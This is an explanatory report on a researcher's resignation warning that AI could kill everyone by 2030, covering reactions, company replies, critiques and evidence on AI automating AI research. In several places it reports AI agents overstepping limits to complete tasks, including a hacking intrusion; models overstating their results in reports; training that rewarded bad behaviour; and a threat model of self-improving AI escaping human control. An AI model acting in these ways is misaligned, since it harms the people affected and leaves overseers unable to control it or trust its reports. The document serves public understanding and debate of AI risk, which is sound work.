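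In Britain the MP Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for a multinational treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence". He wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, and asked Burnham to raise the subject at upcoming G7 and G20 meetings. Jones cited Hubinger's comments but did not say whether he thought they were right. His case for a treaty did not depend on Coxon being right about extinction. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" before the companies' stock market listings, and wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in". He said he was not proposing a ban on innovation.

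### Who endorsed what

A dash in the table means that the person's quoted remarks do not address the point.

| Supporter | Builders hold this fear | The danger is real | The companies act irresponsibly | Development should slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, above 10% within a decade | No: Anthropic is "trying its best" | — |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Yes, senior staff most of all | Yes, without a figure | —, though he cites commercial incentives | Signed the July letter and says many staff want to slow down |
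| Joe Benton, formerly Anthropic | Yes: "broadly accurate" | Yes, humanity "may not survive" | In part: competition makes them all underinvest in safety | Wants much more preparation first |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | — | Yes, if superintelligence comes before more robust alignment | — | — |
| Bernie Sanders, US senator | — | Yes: "extraordinary dangers" | — | Yes, with a pause and a ban on superintelligence |
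| Darren Jones, British MP | — | Takes no side | — | Wants a treaty to regulate development, not a ban |

Nobody in the table plainly repeated Coxon's accusation that the companies are acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger contradicted it in the case of his own employer. Current staff are best placed to judge the accusation, but they have obvious reasons not to make it in public, so their silence does not show that they reject it. Anthropic's safety staff had said the company was in danger of failing at something it was seriously trying to do, but headlines saying that colleagues "backed" Coxon could easily leave readers thinking they had called it reckless.

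Others also supported slowing down, including the heads of the companies, who endorsed various forms of pacing. The proposals described as pacing range from Sanders's pause to developing tools that nobody may ever use.

### 2030 or 2036?

Coxon wrote in his thread that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away at most. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, to September 2036. Marks wrote of "the next few years" without giving a year.

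The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. Its readers would not learn that this date, the later of the two, came from someone who still worked at the company.

Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but he gave no probability of that happening by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4.3 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how his own estimate was spread. He finds that self-improvement is arriving faster than expected, so he may think the danger will peak soon, but what he wrote is also consistent with most of the risk falling in the 2030s.

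### The companies' replies

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to a request for comment from Huamani of the Associated Press. Anthropic later replied through a spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

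Anthropic had weakened that policy in February. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. That may be true, but Coxon had just resigned over the same reasoning, so citing the policy did little to answer him. City AM also cited a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An outside test would have been one way to check the spokesperson's claims about safeguards.

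The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way" to pace how it releases powerful models. This differs from Coxon's minimum request, which was that companies not use their powerful internal models to speed up work on the next ones. A company could delay a release by six months and use the model internally throughout. Pacing releases would give the public and other companies more time to prepare, but would not by itself slow recursive self-improvement, which Coxon and Hubinger both fear most.

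The reply left unclear whether Anthropic as a company shares Hubinger's view of extinction, since "unprecedented risks" could mean that or something much milder. Azeem Azhar, an AI investor and researcher whom Deutscher quoted, wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk should appear in its S-1, the document in which a company going public must describe its risks to investors. A company that leaves a serious risk out of an S-1 may have to answer for it in court, so it has less room to be vague there than in a spokesperson's statement.

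### Should worried staff leave or stay?

Coxon had asked researchers to call for different conditions but had not told them to quit. Some people still left or urged others to leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

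The most prominent appeal came from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and instead describe themselves as locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Hubinger had admitted much the same about Anthropic two weeks earlier, but Bengio was accusing the companies. On 8 October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

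Bengio (2026) began by saying that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. After ChatGPT's release, he could no longer bear the contradiction. His account implies that lab staff are badly placed to judge their own reasons for staying. This is a fair warning, though it does not show that those reasons are wrong.

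Marks had given the simplest of those reasons in September. He wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes. If the companies are going to build these systems anyway, someone has to try to make them safe, and the people who do so need access to the most capable models before release. The British institute's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows how easily outsiders can lose that access. If everyone who is worried resigns, the least worried people will be left to make the decisions. Staff who stay can also tell the public things that outsiders cannot, and Hubinger's admission attracted so much attention because he still held his job.

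This argument has the same form as Anthropic's case for racing, which is that the technology is coming regardless and it is better for careful people to build it. Anyone who finds that reasoning unconvincing for the company should hesitate to accept it for an employee. But resigning does not guarantee a better result. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

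Whether someone should stay at an AI company may depend on their job. Coxon's work on pretraining directly added to the speed he objected to. A safety researcher like Marks has a better case for staying. But the two kinds of work aren't fully separate, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product, and a company can point to its safety team when critics accuse it of recklessness.

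Benton took a third course by leaving Anthropic for METR, an AI evaluator that had published an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August. Such an evaluator can examine the companies without taking part in their race, as long as they keep giving it access.

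## Why did the warning spread, and what did its critics say?

Coxon's thread spread much further than any earlier warning from someone leaving an AI company. The first of its seven posts had about 76 million views by the next morning. Axios reported 115 million later on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million the day after in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. On 13 September the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts in *I Agree With Jacob*. Osterhout (2026) gave the same number of views two days later in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Most of the views therefore came within about two days of posting.

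By then the story had spread well beyond X. Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN on the night of 9 September. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Gizmodo noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, a day after he first spoke out. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the story, and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote that this was the first such warning to reach her group chat with reporters who do not cover technology. One of them, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse".

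### What the view count measures

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it. One person can add several views, so the 169 million views came from a smaller, unknown number of people. Lichtenberg mistakenly treated each view as a separate person with an opinion when he wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X".

Fewer than one in 200 views of Coxon's post led to a like, and about one in 1,000 led to a repost. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his post had about 5,000 reposts from roughly a million views, or one in 200. People who saw Sharma's post were about five times as likely to repost it, perhaps because most of them already followed the subject. Coxon's post reached a great many people who did not.

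On X, Coxon's sentence about killing everyone probably reached more people through a reply by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, than through Coxon's own post. Coxon's first post does not mention extinction. His third does, and it had 24.1 million views on 10 September, about a sixth as many as the first. Hubinger's reply, which quoted the third post and agreed with it, had 40.2 million.

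### Earlier departures

Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier warnings since 2023, often from people more senior than Coxon.

| Who | Left | When | Main complaint | How it reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | AI was advancing much faster than he had expected | New York Times interview |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Forum posts, then press interviews |
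| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Post on X, 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Post on X, about 1 million views |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising, and ChatGPT's power to manipulate users | New York Times essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | The labs were "gambling with our lives" | Post on X, 169 million views in five days |

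These people did not all give the same warning. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising strategy, which has little to do with extinction. Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research, so he was better placed than Coxon to judge its safety work, but a general reader would have struggled to tell from his letter what he was afraid of. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) called the letter cryptic and noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but gave no example. He blamed the world's peril on a series of interconnected crises as well as on AI, and Gizmodo reported that his footnote about those crises cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

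Kokotajlo's case is closer. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose his shares as a result, and he went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose work Coxon said he hoped to emulate. Leike was also specific, and had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. His best-known line is about a company's priorities, while Coxon's is about everyone dying, so Lichtenberg overstated the similarity when he called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Even so, the difference in wording seems too small to explain 28 times as many views.

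### Why this one?

Forlini and her editor, Jeremy Kahn, thought the Hugging Face intrusion had prepared the public. It was a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the employees' letter came only a week after OpenAI's admission and drew much less attention. However, the letter did not mention extinction.

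According to paddo, the warning spread because the companies' staff publicly agreed with it, after mostly keeping quiet about earlier resignations. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon began posting, before most of the views had accumulated. More people joined in the next day. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his job to think about how to stop it. Their posts suggest that the fear is common at DeepMind, where Coxon had not worked.

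However, Wang posted about 16 hours after Coxon, when the thread already had tens of millions of views. She and others may have spoken up because it was already famous, which would make their confirmation partly a result of the spread as well as a cause of it.

Lichtenberg pointed to anger about data centres. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone outside the industry cared about them. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction. Forlini also pointed to worries about jobs.

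These polls show that many Americans already distrusted the industry, but not that they feared extinction. People can be angry about an electricity bill without believing Coxon's third post. The resentment probably helps explain why politicians of both parties responded so quickly, since they already had constituents who wanted something done about AI companies. It does less to explain why people on X shared this post in particular.

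Forlini also credited the warning's spread to Coxon's "authoritative confidence". Coxon spoke in short sentences and did not hedge, which made him easy to quote. Hinton had put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but a range is harder to turn into a headline than "it could kill us all". Coxon's confidence also made it easy to turn the warning into a deadline. Davila Montenegro, a physicist who writes about scientific communication, pointed out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that a forecast for 2030 needs an argument for each stage, from building a dangerous capability to deploying it, getting past the safeguards and killing everyone.

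### Was it a campaign?

Some critics thought the spread was organised. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message might arrange.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer found that accounts of people who warn of human extinction from AI had amplified the thread in its first minutes. He traced their funding to networks backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, both of whom have invested in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that Coxon came forward so soon after a radical AI bill was introduced. Elon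 Musk, who owns a frontier lab, agreed that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op".

*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposted a more specific allegation that the news site Pirate Wires published on 24 September. Unnamed sources had told the site that a public relations firm called DEY., which represents several prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. One source also said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

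If the allegation is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and they would have some reason to trust him less on other matters. But the allegation rests on anonymous sources, and a publicist's involvement would not make his account of his colleagues' beliefs false. Hubinger, Marks and Wang confirmed that account under their own names. Early promotion may have helped the thread find its first readers, but it is a poor explanation for the next 100 million views, because people who fear AI had promoted similar warnings for years with much less success.

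Luck may have played a larger part than these explanations suggest. Lichtenberg cited Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. Small accidents, such as who shares a post first, can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely.

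paddo preferred the term "preference cascade", borrowed from the blogger thezvi, for a process in which people reveal a belief they had been keeping to themselves once they see others do so. The distinction matters for anyone trying to learn something from the episode. When a researcher at Anthropic admits to a fear she has held for years, outsiders gain information about what researchers believe. When a television viewer becomes frightened after hearing the same clip five times, they gain none. Both things probably happened in September, the first among lab employees and the second among the public.

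The quick agreement from colleagues is the best-supported explanation, since no earlier departure had it to the same degree and Hubinger's own post drew such a large audience. But nobody can test how much difference the data centres or the Hugging Face intrusion made.

### Did Coxon offer any proof?

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". In remarks that Forlini quoted, Lorenz complained that he gave no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that the resulting panic would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. Forlini noted that Coxon had shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that should be shut down and no leader who should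 resign, and suggested no legislation.

Krietzberg is right about the word "whistleblower," which Axios used in its headline to describe Coxon. A whistleblower normally exposes particular wrongdoing, and Coxon alleged none.

The lack of documents matters more for some of Coxon's claims than for others. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The natural evidence for that is their own testimony, which several of them gave within a day. He also said that neither company was acting responsibly. Lorenz could reasonably expect an example of that, but Coxon gave none. By then the companies had published their own detailed accounts of the summer's intrusions, which readers could use to judge their conduct, but Coxon added nothing to those accounts.

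The charge that Coxon had no policy is weaker. Forlini described the appeal to fellow researchers as his main call to action and did not discuss the pacing agreements or temporary ban in the thread. Her complaint holds for the details, since a legislator persuaded by the thread would still have had to work out nearly everything.

Forlini did not think the post did more harm than good. She suggested that its lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove a case first. The colleagues who replied did offer mostly opinions and few documents.

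Sebastian Benthall objected to a different kind of vagueness. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he used a standard way of breaking down a risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the chance of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. The exposure here is enormous, since it includes every human life from the catastrophe onwards. But Benthall found the hazard poorly defined, because "AI" covers too many things to name a danger, and he wondered what Marks meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. Multiplying a huge exposure by an undefined hazard gives an alarming answer that nobody can check. Coxon was more specific about the hazard, warning of systems that improve themselves until people cannot control them.

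The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's experience, writing that he was surprised by such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been in the job for four months, and Bremmer ignored the years he had already spent at OpenAI.

### Was it marketing?

Ough described a suspicion that many sceptics shared. In this view, talk of overwhelmingly powerful AI excites investors and frightens voters, who then demand regulation. If the leading labs can influence the rules, compliance may become so expensive that small competitors never catch up. Benthall also noted that the warning came when share sales were imminent.

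Coxon had denied in the thread that the fear was a marketing stunt, and he had a strong answer to the charge that he was promoting Anthropic. Employees there must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. Someone who cared mainly about money would have had an obvious reason to wait until November, since the company's listing was approaching.

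His departure is therefore decent evidence that he was sincere, and it removes one motive for exaggerating. It is not evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Headlines saying he "gave up his equity" slightly overstate the sacrifice. He gave up the prospect of shares he did not yet own, whereas Kokotajlo had been ready to lose vested shares.

Forlini commented that leaving early shielded Coxon from suspicion over Anthropic's listing, but Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI. He could gain if fear of AI raised the value of every leading lab, or if his resignation damaged OpenAI's main competitor. This is a real conflict of interest, but his behaviour doesn't fit a financial motive well. In interviews he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, and he asked for limits on the research that both companies are counting on. Those limits would probably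 reduce the value of his shares.

The wider theory, that the companies themselves encourage this talk, is harder to rule out. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that it was wrong and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He said he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving. Zeteo asked whether they would still give up their equity once the listing made them rich. That is a fair question, because Thomas can say he would give up the money without having to do it.

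But a resignation accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives would be a strange way to advertise weeks before selling shares to the public. The company responded by talking about its safeguards, as a company does when it wants to reassure investors. The argument about regulation also fits Coxon's proposals poorly, because a ban on improving model capabilities, or on using powerful internal models to speed up research, would bind the largest labs first. Thayer's theory partly conflicts with the marketing theory, because a campaign to regulate AI into oblivion would hurt a share sale. Fear can still have commercial value, since investors may take the staff's sincere fear of a product as proof that it is powerful.

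### Why keep building it?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, focused less on Coxon than on the people who agreed with him and stayed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he called their rhetoric "deranged". He wrote that several employees of an American company had publicly said that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably could not keep it from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping.

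Newport thought they were really talking about one kind of system. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and reports back. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport noted that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. In his view the summer's hacking involved agents with four further properties:

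- access to hacking tools and information
- a model with its guardrails removed
- few or no checks on the actions the agent may take
- permission to run for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

Newport proposed that the companies stop making this kind of agent more powerful. He argued that they would lose almost no revenue, because customers do not need such agents. He guessed that the companies persist because their leaders hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, but he thought they could still do a great deal of harm.

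Newport's title is unfair, because a threat implies an intention and Hubinger and Marks were describing a fear. He is also wrong to say they had no interest in stopping, since Marks had written that many of his colleagues desperately wanted to slow down. Both men work on making AI safer, which Newport does not distinguish from making it more capable.

His remedy might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not deal with what they fear. Hubinger was worried about AI that builds better AI, and agents can do that without hacking tools. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded the bad behaviour, so the unusual test was not its only cause. Long-running agents are becoming useful for research, so it is doubtful that the companies could give them up without losing much.

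These problems don't undermine Newport's moral objection. Someone who thinks a technology has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone needs an extraordinarily good reason to help build it. The labs' reason is that if they stop, less careful developers will take the lead. On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. This did not impress paddo, who argued that a chief executive who accepts that the danger is real and carries on is really claiming the right to "hold the wheel".

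The labs' answer assumes, without showing, that their rivals would be more reckless and that keeping a careful company in front makes those rivals safer instead of making them hurry. Newport judges the researchers by their own belief that AI could kill everyone, but relies on his own, much lower opinion of the technology when he says they would lose little by stopping. If the researchers are right about its power, a company that stops alone may hand a decisive advantage to someone else.

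Even then, the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. Coxon had made nearly the same complaint when he objected to launching such a gamble from a private company's Slack. Newport welcomed a call by the AI critic Gary Marcus to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress might act next. The labs' argument would still apply to a boycott of two companies, because their customers could move to another developer. If a law applied to every developer in the country, the labs could no longer make that argument about domestic competitors, but they could still point to competitors abroad.

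## How strong is the case that AI could cause human extinction by 2030?

Nobody can rule out that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030, but the evidence is very uneven. There is plenty of fairly strong evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. There is much less evidence on whether people could stop a system produced by that research, and almost none on whether it would kill everyone. A careful person could put the probability of extinction by the end of 2030 at several per cent or at well under one per cent.

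Coxon's thread was about systems that improve themselves, and his warning comes true by that route only if five things happen:

1. AI soon does most of the work of AI research.
2. This produces superintelligence before 2031.
3. The superintelligence has aims that its makers did not intend.
4. People cannot stop it.
5. Everyone dies, also before 2031.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each assuming the earlier ones hold. If each of the five links has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 33% chance. That falls to 10% if each link has a 63% chance, and to 1% if each has a 40% chance. Moderate disagreements about each link can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the probability of extinction.

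This arithmetic can mislead because the links are not independent. If AI research accelerates out of control in 2027, companies will also have less time to align their models and governments less time to react. Estimates of the fourth link based on how well people control today's models will therefore probably be too low. Overestimates are also common, since a detailed story often feels more likely than it is.

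### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of progress is METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its time horizon.

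In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued at that pace, the horizon would be about nine working weeks at the end of 2027 and roughly 180 working years at the end of 2030. The 2030 figure mostly shows how far a four-year extrapolation goes beyond the data.

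The data is most limited for the longest tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time,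 longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looks, but the growth since March 2025 lies outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

It is less clear how far these results apply to work that cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a mathematical answer and hard for a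 choice of research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed answer. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into groups, with 378 kinds of work at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement).

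At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. No kind of work reached level 5.

Anthropic was using its own model to grade its own model, so it compared the ratings with those of staff. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, reports that Claude and the staff gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. Claude is evidently no worse a judge than the staff, but the 26% depends on where a rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4, so one-level disagreements there change it. The rise over six months is more informative than any single month's figure.

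OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead measures how often an agent completes a researcher's task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

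*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

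*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks had misled forecasters. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's central estimate was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. If agents can be trusted only with 12-minute tasks, AI is a long way from running a research programme.

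Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a description of ordinary office work. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for research, where people also fail often. A company can run many attempts at once and keep the ones that work, if the results are easy to check. An agent that finishes only a third of its day-long jobs could therefore still speed up research a great deal.

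The most direct evidence on that speed comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from August to October. The company's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025, and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

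METR had no comparison group, and when it added other companies' models to the trend, the increase fell to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Still, the conclusion fits Anthropic's August report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

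AI models are better at helping with research than at coming up with the ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun the code behind a published paper and try to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and got nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. In October 2026 Epoch AI described a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

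A smaller result points the other way. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude chose with the one the human researcher chose. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This judgement is narrower than the judgement needed to start a new line of research, but it appears to be improving.

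The first link, that AI will do most of the work of AI research by the end of 2030, is the best supported of the five and may well prove true. But even then, people could still be supplying most of the important ideas, and the second link may depend on those ideas.

### Would this produce superintelligence before 2031?

AI can speed up research without progress continuing to accelerate, because each new generation of models may need more research than the last. Suppose the next generation takes 12 months to build, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the following two take 9 months and just under 7, so progress accelerates. If each makes research only 1.3 times as fast, they take about 14 and 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more each time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows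 the real ones.

A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so even a thousand AI agents working nonstop would have to wait for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest version of this objection, since extra AI labour had already brought a large gain without running into a shortage. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate research, but only moderately more confident that explosive progress would follow, because a shortage could still emerge later. METR saw no clear bottleneck in the following 12 months, though its view had changed several times during the investigation.

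The forecasters at the AI Futures Project added METR's finding to their model on 10 November. All six then expected that, at some point in 2027, an AI would be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research taste of its best people. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

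Globaia also reports an objection by three writers at Scheme, who pointed out that METR's data fits a single jump in speed as well as it fits a self-reinforcing loop. A jump would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in 2027, compared with four or five in a loop, by the AI Futures model. If the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, the Scheme writers expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. The three-year difference is large for anyone planning a response, but both dates fall within Coxon's decade.

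Ege Erdil, a researcher who is more doubtful about a fast take-off, gave his estimates on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. By these estimates, superintelligence by 2030 is unlikely, but a 20% chance within about two years is still high for the sceptical side of a debate.

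### Would it have the wrong aims?

The summer's intrusions showed models ignoring limits to finish tasks people had set them. But a superintelligence would be dangerous in the way Coxon feared only if its aims conflicted with human survival, or if it had so little regard for people that it would sacrifice them to reach some other goal. It would also have to keep those aims through further training.

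Some evidence on whether developers can prevent this is encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This lends some support to the hope Samuel Marks described, that AI can learn to align its successors.

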